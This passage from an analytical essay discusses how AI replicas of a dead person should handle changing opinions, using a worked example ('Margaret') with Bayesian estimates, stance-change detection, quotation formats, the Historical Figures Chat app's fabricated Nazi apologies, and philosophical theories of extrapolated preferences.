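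*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the rule behind the choices was changing. For some participants it changed in a consistent direction, as they came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. These participants may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had a list of choices without the reasons for them. They say that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the preference changed. An operator who has a person's letters is better placed to find that out,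 since letters often give reasons.

A host model can add reversals that don't come from the person. Bang and colleagues drew two independent answers from each simulated respondent and counted how often they fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. With one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate, under the standard ways of writing a persona. These included adding a life story, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and raising the randomness of its answers.

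Their own method gave each persona fixed traits, including a level of interest in politics and particular issues on which it disagreed with its party. They also sharpened the model's answers by shifting probability towards the options it already favoured. This reduced switching to 7.4%. Not every model has this problem. On Gemma, a second open model, almost every type of persona switched less often than people do, and the new method's personas hardly ever switched (0.4%).

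Those personas represented types of voter, and a replica with a real person's letters in its context window might be more consistent, but an operator should check by asking it the same question twenty times. If it supports nuclear power in seventeen answers and opposes it in three, the three are evidence about the host model, not about Margaret.

### Wobble over days and change over decades

Margaret's nuclear passages span 28 years, much longer than ten days. Sociologists have studied longer gaps with panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. In one account, called active updating, people revise their opinions as they encounter new information and have new experiences. In the competing account, called settled dispositions, people form their outlook early in life and their later answers vary around it.

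The order of a person's answers can show whether they keep updating their views or have settled dispositions. If they keep updating, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first, because the second already reflects what they had learned by then. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers should predict the third about equally well. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, ran this comparison on 183 survey items and concluded that most of the change they observed was temporary or measurement error.

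This result counts against the latest-wins rule. If someone's disposition is settled, an old statement is as good a guide to it as a new one, and the best estimate uses all of them. An operator who always picks the newest statement is partly picking up random variation in what the person said.

But the result may depend on how long the surveys ran. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while studies with longer panels had found changes after major life transitions. Its own analysis uses six long-running panels and allows for both early imprinting and later change. The long panels are the better comparison for a record like Margaret's, because between 1989 and 2014 she could have had children, changed jobs, lost her parents and seen climate change become front-page news.

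Averages also hide differences between individuals. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, note that earlier methods couldn't distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. Both patterns could produce the same overall stability, but they have opposite implications for a replica. If a few people changed a lot, most people's old opinions are safe to repeat and a few people's are badly wrong, and the survey can't show which group Margaret belonged to.

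*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached such different conclusions partly because they asked whether people change and not how much. An index of a person's views should also record how much each view changed. If someone moves from fierce opposition to grudging acceptance, a column with only "for" and "against" can't show how that differs from becoming an enthusiast.

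### Did Margaret change her mind?

Margaret's papers contain one statement against nuclear power and two later ones in favour. To turn this into probabilities, the operator assumes, before reading anything, a 10% chance that she really changed her mind, once, between 1989 and 2014. The operator also assumes that Margaret's starting view was equally likely to be for or against, and that each statement has a 4.2% chance of being a slip, meaning that it expressed the opposite of the view she held at the time.

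The first two figures are illustrative, but the slip rate is based on the ten-day survey. If a person's view stays the same, two of her statements disagree when exactly one is a slip. That happens 2 × 0.042 × 0.958 = 8.0% of the time, close to the 8.1% the survey found.

Margaret then has four possible histories. For each one, the table gives the chance that it is true, as judged before reading her papers, and the chance that it is true and led to the statements in those papers.

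| Her real history | Before reading | With the 1989 and 2014 statements | With 2017 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always against | 45% | 1.81% | 0.08% |
| Always in favour | 45% | 1.81% | 1.73% |
| Against, then in favour | 5% | 4.59% | 4.40% |
| In favour, then against | 5% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Total | 100% | 8.22% | 6.21% |

The row in which she was always in favour starts at 45%, half of the 90% for no change. In that row the 1989 letter was a slip and the 2014 letter wasn't, which gives 0.45 × 0.042 × 0.958 = 1.81%. If she went from against to in favour, neither letter was a slip, so the figure is 0.05 × 0.958 × 0.958 = 4.59%. Adding the 2017 article multiplies each row by 0.958 if she was in favour by then and by 0.042 if she wasn't.

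With only the first two statements, there is a 56% chance that she changed her mind (the rows with a change add up to 4.60 out of 8.22) and a 78% chance that she ended in favour (the rows that end in favour add up to 6.40 out of 8.22). Including the 2017 article raises the chance of a change to 71% (4.40 out of 6.21) and the chance that she ended in favour to 99% (6.13 out of 6.21).

Her final view is therefore nearly certain, but it is still in doubt whether she changed her mind, because two possible histories end with her in favour of nuclear power. Either she was against it and later changed her mind, or she was in favour all along and the 1989 letter misrepresents her, perhaps because she wrote it in a bad week or to support a neighbour's campaign. The 2017 article all but rules out a third history, in which she was always against, since she would then have to have misstated her view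 twice. But it fits the other two equally well, so it can't help to choose between them.

More articles from her later years wouldn't help much either. Ten more endorsements would raise the chance that she changed her mind only to 72%. A second objection from around 1989 would raise it to 97%, because if she hadn't changed her mind, both objections would have to be slips. An operator who wants to know whether Margaret changed her mind should search the older boxes or find a sentence in which she says she did.

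The answer about her final view also survives changes to the assumptions much better:

| Assumptions | She changed her mind | She ended in favour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 71% | 99% |
| 30% prior chance of change | 90% | Over 99% |
| 1% slip rate | 92% | Over 99% |
| 14% slip rate | 37% | 91% |

A 1% slip rate might suit a carefully drafted letter, because writing one takes more thought than ticking a box in a survey. The 14% rate is close to what Boerstler and colleagues found for difficult kidney choices. If Margaret found nuclear power as difficult, she probably never changed her mind, but she still very likely ended up in favour of it.

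All these figures assume that slips are independent, meaning that one misleading statement doesn't make another more likely. This is often untrue of real records. If Margaret copied the 2017 article from her 2014 letter, the two are closer to one statement, and the figures fall back towards 56% and 78%. The same goes for two pieces written to please the same group of friends. An operator should check how many separate occasions the statements represent before counting them.

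The index can therefore list Margaret's 2017 view as her last without saying that she changed her mind, a claim that has about a three in ten chance of being false. It can say that she wrote against it in 1989 and in favour of it in 2014 and 2017, which is true under every row of the table.

### Finding switches automatically

A person can read Margaret's papers in a few weekends, but not forty years of somebody's email. For large records, the operator needs software that labels each statement as for, against or neutral on a claim, then finds where the label changes.

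Short messages are hard to label because they often make sense only to someone who knows the writer. Showing the software the writer's earlier messages seems to help when the model has been trained to use them. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple classifier on top. Adding the writer's earlier tweets slightly lowered the score, from 64.3 to 63.0 out of 100, but a version trained further on text grouped by author scored 67.1 with the same history.

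*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where changes occur in a person's posts. It trains a language model on sequences of posts in date order, starting with short, simple sequences and moving on to long ones where changes are rare. It also gives the model explicit signals about where each post falls in time. The paper tests five open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on five collections of text, two of which involve changes of stance.

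One collection consists of Twitter conversations about rumours, and the model has to predict whether the stance switches at a given post. The label depends on how many tweets support the rumour and how many deny or question it, so it tracks the group's overall stance. The other collection, which is closer to Margaret's case, comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. The model is given a reply and the original author's earlier comments on the same topic, and predicts whether the reply changed that author's mind.

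Ali and colleagues report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses real cases or raises false alarms. It counts "change" and "no change" equally, however rare changes are. On the rumours, the best score was 0.59, from a 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 0.13 without the special training. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because switches and non-switches are almost equally common there. On Change My View, the best score was 0.74, and the same model scored 0.71 without the training. Only about 3% of the replies changed anyone's mind, so always answering "no change" would score roughly 0.49. The best detectors beat these baselines but still make many mistakes. The models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones would probably do better.

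Two of the paper's side results support the order of work described above. On Change My View, two of the trained models scored higher with the author's comments on the same topic than with all of the author's comments (0.62 against 0.56, and 0.62 against 0.58, when given three worked examples). That favours grouping by claim before looking for changes. In a separate test on mental-health posts, one trained model's accuracy dropped when the researchers fed it internal signals from a history in scrambled order. Wrong dates will also make a detector that relies on order less accurate.

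Another problem is that false alarms can outnumber real changes when changes are rare. Suppose a much better detector were right 90% of the time, both on passages that contain a real change and on those that don't. In a record of 1,000 passages, 30 of which contain a real change, it would flag 27 of those and 97 others, so nearly four out of five of its flags would be wrong. That's tolerable if a relative or an archivist reads the 124 flagged passages, but not if the operator lets the software delete every view it flags as abandoned.

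Change My View is also an unusually easy place to study changes of mind, because its users go there to have their opinions challenged and award a "delta" when someone changes their mind. Margaret's letters have no such markers. A detector could identify 2014 as the year her statements changed, but it would flag a real change of mind, a joke and a letter written to please a friend in the same way.

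## Repeating what the person actually said

With a dated index of Margaret's views, a replica can answer many questions by repeating what she wrote. A grandchild who doubts an answer can check it against the letter or article it came from. Kurzweil and Story imagine a grandfather's bot that makes this easy by linking to scans of the family's documents. Repeating Margaret's words also avoids inventing opinions and preserves the evidence of how her thinking developed. A replica that merged her papers into one up-to-date position would hide that she once argued the opposite, which a grandchild struggling with the same question may most want to know.

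### Four ways to repeat a view

A replica can play back a passage as it stands, quote it with its date, paraphrase it with its date, or set out everything the person wrote on the subject in order. If a grandchild asks what Margaret thought about nuclear power, the four answers might look like this (her wording is invented):

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Verbatim playback | "We should be building more nuclear plants now. We ought to have started twenty years ago." |
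| Dated quotation | In 2017 Margaret wrote in a newsletter for retired teachers: "We should be building more nuclear plants now. We ought to have started twenty years ago." |
| Dated paraphrase | In 2017 Margaret argued that the country should build more nuclear plants because of climate change, and that it should have started in the 1990s. |
| Sequence of views | In 1989 Margaret wrote to the local newspaper that the country should build no more nuclear plants, because of Chernobyl and the waste. In 2014 she told a friend that it should build more, because coal kills more people. In 2017 she argued for more plants again, this time because of climate change, and thought the country should have started twenty years earlier. |

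Playback keeps the most of Margaret's voice but gives the listener the least context. Listeners will interpret "now" and "twenty years ago" relative to when they hear them. In 2026, a grandchild would think "twenty years ago" meant 2006, when she meant 1997. Letters are full of such phrases ("this government", "the new head"), so playback without dates gets less reliable every year, even if the software always finds the right passage. A dated quotation fixes this by adding a clause that says when she said it.

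A paraphrase can explain these references to the listener, add the reason from elsewhere in the article, and use words that a nine-year-old knows. But the host model usually writes the paraphrase and may overstate the view. For example, "Margaret was a great supporter of nuclear power" sounds close to what she wrote but goes further than her papers support. A reader can catch this if the replica shows the original sentence underneath.

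Only the sequence includes her 1989 view. It also reveals an oddity in the quotation, where Margaret thought the country should have started building in 1997, just eight years after she wrote that it should build no more. It lets the program mention her earlier views, as her instructions require, without claiming that she changed her mind. The sequence is longer than a dated quotation, so it is worth using only when her statements disagree, perhaps with the latest view first for listeners who won't wait for the end.

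### How an accurate quotation can mislead

Suppose Margaret emailed a friend in 2019 to say that she no longer supported nuclear power because it cost too much, and the only copy is in the friend's email account. The replica would quote the 2017 article accurately, with its date, and the grandchild would still misunderstand her final view. Reading her papers more carefully wouldn't fix this, but the operator can have the replica call the article "the latest statement in her papers" instead of "her final view".

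If someone quotes Margaret's 2005 memo on phones in a current argument about smartphones, she seems to be taking part in that argument. Her reason, that pupils text each other, would correct that impression, so a quotation should include the reason wherever the record contains one.

The builder also has to choose what to quote. In Kurzweil and Story's example, the builder makes two bots of the same grandfather, one to preserve his sense of humour and the other to tell his descendants about his experience in the Second World War. Every line in both could be genuine, but a child who talked only to the funny one would still have an odd picture of him. Kurzweil and Story see such choices as interpretation and a valuable part of the work. That seems fair as long as users know that somebody made the choice and roughly what they left out.

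Families and companies also have reasons to leave out unwelcome views. Index on Censorship warns that relatives who want a sanitised reminder may permit only palatable words, and that content moderation on the underlying language model may water down the person's views further. It adds that the dead "have no redress". Suppose a man's papers contain ten remarks about trade unions, eight of them hostile, and his son, a union organiser, approves only the two friendly ones for the replica. Each answer would quote the man accurately, but together they would reverse his position. An operator can detect this by comparing the approved remarks, which are all friendly, with the full index, where only 20% are.

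### The repentant Nazis of 2023

In January 2023 the developer Sidhant Chadda launched Historical Figures Chat, an app that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to simulate conversations with 20,000 people from the past. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that Zane Cooper, a doctoral student, asked the simulated Henry Ford about his antisemitism. Ford had published many anti-Jewish articles, but the simulation denied hating Jews and replied that the articles "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them".

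A simulation of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Holocaust, also told a user, "I have come to regret the terrible acts that were committed in my name", according to a Washington Post report excerpted on the history site Bunk. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* adds that the app falsely claimed that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, was not intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews.

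The real Himmler told SS officers in 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. An app that only repeated recorded views could have quoted that speech. Ford's case is more complicated. He published an apology in 1927 while facing a libel suit over the articles, but he also accepted a medal from Nazi Germany in 1938. The app's answer was close to the apology Ford had signed, but it left out the date, the lawsuit and the medal, so a pupil had no way to judge whether he meant it.

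According to The Jerusalem Post, Chadda defended the false answers by arguing that real people aren't always honest and that a politician will give a political answer. He had a point, since Himmler might well have lied if questioned. But the app didn't label its Himmler answer as a likely lie, and it had no statement by Himmler to base the answer on.

Chadda's safeguards may have made things worse. He told NBC News, as quoted by NDTV, that if the model's output was racist, sexist or hateful, "I actually omit the response entirely". The Jerusalem Post reports that NBC got an error message when it asked the app's Nazis for their general views on Jews. A filter like this removes the answers closest to what a Nazi really believed and lets apologies and denials through. Each conversation began with a warning about accuracy, but that does little for a user who has nothing to check the answers against.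 Chadda conceded, in Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, that ChatGPT's confidence and inaccuracy are a "dangerous combination" for users who assume its facts have sources.

### The host model's own views

Models newer than GPT-3 still give present-day views to characters from the past. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which presents a model of Victorian prose, argues that current models easily mimic nineteenth-century diction but keep modern scientific, political and ethical assumptions.

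*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured how firmly a model holds a character's beliefs. The researchers used 15 historical personas, including ten real people, such as Darwin and Aristotle, and five general types from a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 statements that are now known to be false but that the person would probably have accepted. Darwin's included the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They also wrote false statements that the person would have rejected, on similar topics.

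The researchers gave the model its character in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the person, the period and the limits of the person's knowledge. Another was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the context window. A third was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The deepest, Open Character Training, started from a short account of the character's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this account over its usual answers, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

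In the challenge test, the researchers put one of the false beliefs in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Open Character Training |
|---|---|---|
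| Stood by false claims the person would have believed | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Stood by false claims the person would have rejected | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Reasoned from the person's false beliefs | 34.5% | 70.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a convincing character. When the researchers asked these models for their name, birthplace and occupation, 98.4% of the answers were in character. But the models gave up the character's beliefs at the first objection. Prompting and biographical facts produced even less resistance.

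The researchers also used truth probes to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a sentence. Each probe is a simple statistical classifier, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements to find the combination of activations that best separates the two. The researchers applied this to the characters' beliefs, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of the false beliefs by only 0.05, and Open Character Training raised it by 0.124. So even the deeper training did little to change how the model internally separates true from false.

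Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is, and it doesn't measure belief in the human sense. But its scores were somewhat related to the models' behaviour. The fine-tuned models stood by about 27% of claims that scored well above average and about 7% of those that scored well below.

The most worrying finding for replicas is that the models often retracted a belief while staying in character, which would be harder to notice than breaking character. If a grandchild told Margaret's replica that many experts disagree with her about phones, the replica might concede the point in her voice and with her favourite phrases, and the family might remember this as Margaret changing her mind.

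The percentages may not carry over to opinions like hers. The study used factual claims now known to be false, but there is no settled answer on nuclear power for the model to fall back on. A persistent user might still get the replica to agree, but the study can't show how often.

Deeper training may help, but it also creates problems. The models with Open Character Training also defended more than one in eight of the false claims the person would have rejected, and they denied modern truths far more often than the untrained model did. A replica of Margaret built this way might stubbornly defend opinions she never held. Someone would also have to write the account of her worldview that the training starts from, and any mistake in it would become part of the model.

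A dated attribution such as "In 2005 Margaret wrote that pupils should not have phones in class" avoids much of the difficulty, because the model doesn't have to defend an opinion it would otherwise reject. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test such statements, but their fine-tuned models stood by 64.9% of claims that were true both today and in the character's time, compared with 14.2% of false beliefs. The models still gave up about a third of the true claims under mild pressure. When a user objects, it would be safer for the software to retrieve the memo again and show it than to leave the model to argue.

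### Telling the model what year it is

An easier way to keep modern views out is to tell the model that it is speaking from a particular year. This helps, but later knowledge still shows up in its answers.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could ignore everything after a given date when told to. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 68% of direct questions about later changes in the world. When a later event was relevant but not mentioned in the question, the model gave the right answer for the earlier date only 39% of the time. These questions are harder because a model can use later knowledge without mentioning it. For example, if a replica set in 2019 is asked whether a school should book a large trip for spring 2020 and advises against it because of "uncertainty", it may be drawing on the pandemic.

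Their remedy was to have the model write two short statements before answering, one restating its cutoff date and one recalling relevant facts from before that date, with their years. This raised the two success rates to 80% and 59%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked much less well, and on the harder questions it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. All three models they tested are now dated, and current ones may leak less.

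A date can also change how a simulated person behaves, though the evidence is mixed. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, gave language models detailed life stories and had them play a game in which one person divides money with another. Real Americans give more to supporters of their own party, and this gap was much larger in a 2019 study than in a 2014 one. To set the date, the researchers inserted an exchange in which an interviewer asks what year it is and the simulated person gives the year of the original study. They also tried a filter that removed implausible or inappropriate responses. With Mistral-Small, the average gap in the amounts given was:

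| Set-up | 2014 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| No date, no filter | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Date only | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Filter only | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| Date and filter | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| Real participants | 0.67 | 2.40 |

The date and the filter together came close to the human results. The date alone slightly improved the match for 2019 and worsened it for 2014, although the paper's text describes either technique as an improvement. Moon and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions affected the gap more than the year did. They don't expect the method to work as well for 1950, because the web contains little everyday conversation from that time. Margaret's 1989 letter also predates the web, so the same problem may apply to her.

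The newest models are good at imitating the style of a period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions built from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question came with a description of its setting, such as the date, the kind of book and the author's occupation. When the researchers swapped these descriptions so that they no longer matched the questions, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points, which suggests that accurate details about the setting guide a model. If someone asks GPT-6 to write a passage as if from 1884, a classifier usually dates the result to within four years of 1884.

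But the models overdo it. Underwood and colleagues found that the models wrote characters who said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women who were exaggeratedly pious. The best model scored 71.7 on the writing tasks, where genuine passages average about 90. A host model could therefore distort Margaret's 1989 view by softening it to suit modern opinion or by turning her into a stock anti-nuclear campaigner of the 1980s.

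Researchers can keep all later knowledge out of a model by training it only on old text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie, a model whose training text ends in 1930, or GPT-5.5, and then predict the model's moral judgements. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. A short session with such a model can therefore change what people believe about the past, which makes the model's errors more serious. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people at the time believed. Talkie is also a much weaker writer, scoring 32.9 on the *Chronologic* writing tasks. Ending a model's training text in 2021 would give it information about the world Margaret died in, but wouldn't give it her opinions of that world.

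Some designs let the user choose whether the character stays in its own time. *Mubeen AI* (2025) describes an Arabic language model with an "Authenticity Mode", in which a historical figure can draw only on his own writings and reliable biographies from his era, and a separate mode that applies his outlook to current issues. In the paper's example of the Authenticity Mode, someone asks a scholar about artificial intelligence, and he replies that no knowledge of it has reached him and asks what it is. Separating the modes makes it clear to users when an answer goes beyond the historical record. The model composed the scholar's reply rather than quoting him, so "authentic" here means only that the content stays within the sources.

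### When the view is bigoted or dangerous

Suppose Margaret's papers also include a 1976 letter to her sister, in which she complains that "the immigrant children are holding the whole class back". One of her grandchildren, whose mother came to the country as a child, asks the replica what Margaret thought of her immigrant pupils. The replica could quote the letter with its context, describe the view in the third person, or withhold it.

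Quoting the remark lets the grandchild see exactly how bad it was and judge it for herself. *TimeCapsule* goes further, arguing that critics of colonialism need models that preserve the prejudices of the time and calling modern safety filters "a form of historical revisionism". This is more persuasive for a model that scholars use to study an empire than for a replica that a family talks to at home. A replica with a copy of Margaret's voice would be speaking the insult aloud to the daughter of someone Margaret insulted. Context can also become an excuse. Margaret may have had 38 pupils that year, but that doesn't explain why she blamed those particular children.

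A third-person description might be "In 1976 Margaret blamed immigrants' children for slowing down her class." The grandchild learns the same fact without hearing her grandmother's voice say it, and nobody can cut the answer into an audio clip of Margaret insulting children. But a third-person description can be too euphemistic. "Margaret had some views typical of her generation" leaves out both the group and the accusation, and it's unfair to those of her generation who disagreed. A fair description includes the group, the accusation and the date.

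There are also reasonable grounds for withholding the letter. Margaret wrote it privately to her sister, and one sentence from 45 years before her death could dominate how her grandchildren remember her. The listener may also be eight years old. But the omission can mislead if the replica then says how much Margaret loved all her pupils. An operator who withholds the letter should also block such claims, and the replica should tell the user that it is leaving something out.

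A dangerous view needs different treatment because the harm comes from someone acting on it. If Margaret once recommended rubbing whisky on a teething baby's gums, the replica can report this with its date and add, without speaking as her, that doctors now warn against it. The correction removes most of the risk, so there is little reason to hide the advice. A correction wouldn't reduce the risk from a chemist's working instructions for making a poison, so the replica should withhold those no matter how historically interesting they are.

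A family replica should probably describe a bigoted view in the third person by default and show the original letter as text to adults who ask for it. Withholding the original words is much harder to defend for public figures whose prejudice affected other people. Ford published his articles for a wide readership, and they are a large part of why anyone would ask a replica of him about Jews. The replica should quote them, then quote his apology, give its date of 1927, and mention the libel suit and the 1938 medal.

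## Deciding what "what they would think now" means

A replica can repeat Margaret's 2005 objection to phones in class and give its date, but a grandchild who asks what she would think about phones now wants an extrapolated view. Nobody can judge such an estimate without knowing what it estimates. "What she would think now" can mean four things, and they lead to different answers about phones.

### Four questions in one phrase

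The grandchild may want a prediction of what Margaret would say if someone asked her today, including any mistakes she would make. Or the grandchild may want to know what she would believe if she had the facts right, or if she had also settled the conflicts among her own convictions. "What she would think now" can also mean the view she would reach after years of further reading, argument and thought.

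To separate these, suppose Margaret's teaching notes, which she allowed the program to use, contain three remarks that don't mention phones. She writes that a lesson needs every child's undivided attention, that children learn self-control only if adults trust them with temptation, and that she hopes never to become a teacher who objects to things because they are new.

| Question | Likely answer on phones in class |
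|---|---|
| What would she say if asked today? | Ban them |
| What would she hold with correct facts? | Ban phones that can receive messages during lessons; no stated objection to a phone that can't |
| What would she hold after resolving her contradictions? | Perhaps let pupils keep phones switched off in their bags |
| What would she hold after years of reflection? | Nobody can tell |

Margaret already disliked phones in 2005, and many schools have since banned them. If someone stopped her in the street, she would probably say "ban them" without asking what kind of phone or lesson.

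She objected to phones because of texting. An ordinary smartphone distracts pupils in more ways than a 2005 phone did, so updating the facts strengthens her objection. But if a school installs software that blocks everything except a dictionary until the bell rings, her reason doesn't apply to that phone, and nothing else in the memo counts against it.

In the teaching notes, the remark about undivided attention supports a phone ban, while the one about trusting children with temptation supports leaving the phones with them. Keeping phones switched off in bags would be consistent with both remarks, but Margaret never proposed it.

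Further reflection could lead her to almost any view. She might read about attention for a year and want every screen out of the school. Or she might teach a deaf pupil who follows lessons through live captions on a phone, and come to oppose bans altogether.

Even the plainest of the four questions is ambiguous, because "today" could assume a Margaret who had lived until 2026 and watched her grandchildren grow up with smartphones, or one brought straight from 2021 without those years. The operator has to choose one, and the Margaret of 2021 requires fewer invented experiences.

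### Deciding as the person would have decided

Medicine has long dealt with a similar question through the rule of substituted judgment. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) split the rule into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if she had been able to. The claim is that the right decision is the one she would have chosen.

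Only the question applies to replicas, because the claim rests on respect for the patient's authority over her own treatment. Margaret had no such authority over what schools do about phones, so even a perfect prediction of her opinion wouldn't give her grandchildren a reason to agree with it.

A correct prediction may also leave out Margaret's reasons for her opinion. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's choice from the survey answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age and education. A later proposal would add the patient's own writing, possibly by fine-tuning a language model on it. Critics of the statistical tool objected that surrogates should base their decisions on the reasons that the particular patient would rely on. Rid and Wendler's tool could predict Margaret's answer on phones from her being a retired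 teacher. The prediction might well be right, but the grandchild would learn only what retired teachers tend to think.

Wilkinson and colleagues also distinguish what a person would choose from what she would later be glad others had chosen for her. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. In 2008, someone could have correctly predicted both that she would refuse the transplant and that she would later be glad to have had it, and those predictions would have supported opposite decisions.

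A replica's answer is judged later by whether the source person would be glad it was given in her name. Margaret might have privately come to accept phones and still be cross to hear a program announce it.

Even a living person's approval can be weak evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues describe self-reinforcing preferences, where choosing something makes a person more likely to prefer it afterwards. If a busy professional's replica tells her colleagues that she supports a reorganisation, she may find it easier to go along with that than to correct it. Her agreement a month later wouldn't show that the replica had estimated her view correctly.

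In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) rank a patient's expressed wishes above even a highly accurate prediction of what she would want. They follow the usual medical order, in which expressed wishes come first, then wishes that others infer from her values and past choices, and then her best interests. Their reason is partly that a statement is more direct evidence than a prediction. They also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", because a patient who writes one is making a decision as well as giving evidence of her preferences.

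Margaret's memo is a weaker case, since it decided nothing about her own life. But she took a position in front of her colleagues and had to stand by it in the staff room. A prediction attributes to her a position she never took, so an operator can show a predicted view alongside a recorded one but shouldn't replace the recorded one, however good the model is.

### Whether earlier wishes still bind

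Putting expressed wishes first assumes that they still apply after the person changes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this view in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life a good one. Suppose a woman asks for no life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia, then develops it and seems to enjoy her days. Dworkin held that her earlier decision should govern, because she made it when she could still judge her life as a whole. He used the term "precedent autonomy" for the right to have such earlier decisions followed.

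The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejected this. *Remaining True to Ourselves* cites her view as an example of what it calls the Presentist Model, which holds that a person's former values can't affect her current interests if she can no longer care about those values. It quotes her as writing that incompetent patients' interests are "invariably a function of their physical and mental capacities".

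The dispute is less pressing for a replica of someone who has died. Margaret has no present pleasures that her old convictions could spoil, so Dresser's concern for the living patient gives no reason to set those convictions aside. The dispute becomes pressing if the source person is alive and has dementia. A woman might build a replica at 70 that includes her strict opinions, then cheerfully contradict most of them at 78. Dworkin's view gives her opinions at 70 authority over how others treat her now, while Dresser's treats them only as an accurate account of what she used to believe. Both views allow the replica to report what she believed at 70, as long as nobody uses it to decide on her care.

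Dworkin's distinction also helps an operator choose which views to extrapolate from. A conviction about what makes teaching worthwhile is more likely to bear on new questions than a passing irritation. For example, Margaret's belief in trusting children is a better starting point than her annoyance at a ringtone.

### What a better-informed person would hold

Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water doesn't want to drink bleach. Philosophers have used cases like this to define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. That definition is flawed because a fully informed person lacks some of the ordinary person's needs. Someone going to the cinema needs to look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows.

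Ideal-advisor theories avoid this by asking what the informed self would advise the ordinary self to want. The philosopher Peter Railton's 1986 version, which crazy88 and a co-author quote in a forum essay, defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning.

These theories apply only partly here, because they are about what is good for a person, whereas Margaret's opinion is about what is good for her pupils. On a purely factual matter, such as whether phones lower exam marks, a fully informed Margaret would believe whatever is true, as would anyone else who was fully informed. The corrected answer would not reflect anything particular to Margaret, and the operator might as well give the grandchild the research. Her use of the facts would still be her own, such as how many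 marks she would give up to let children practise self-control.

The same essay summarises four objections to ideal-advisor theories that David Sobel raised in 1994. One is that there are too many advisors, because a person's outlook changes over time. The informed Margaret of 1989 and the informed Margaret of 2017 may disagree, and it isn't clear which should speak for her.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may spoil her ability to judge another fairly. An advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. The last objection is that an advisor used to perfection might conclude that the ordinary person is so limited that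 she would be better off dead.

The point about experience matters most for replicas. Margaret never taught a class in which every pupil owned a smartphone. Correcting facts works for things she could have learned from a page of text, but if her opinion would have depended on teaching such a class for a term, a briefing about screen time can't supply it.

crazy88 and the co-author reply to Sobel with a parliament. A computer would simulate several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting dates and along different paths, and have them vote and trade. This answers the objection about too many advisors and avoids the amnesia, though they concede that the choice of members could distort the vote. They also point out that a method for estimating someone's values can tolerate errors that would ruin a definition of them. A replica's operator needs only an estimate, so the reply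 is fairly good. But the operator would also decide how many seats the Margaret of 1989 gets.

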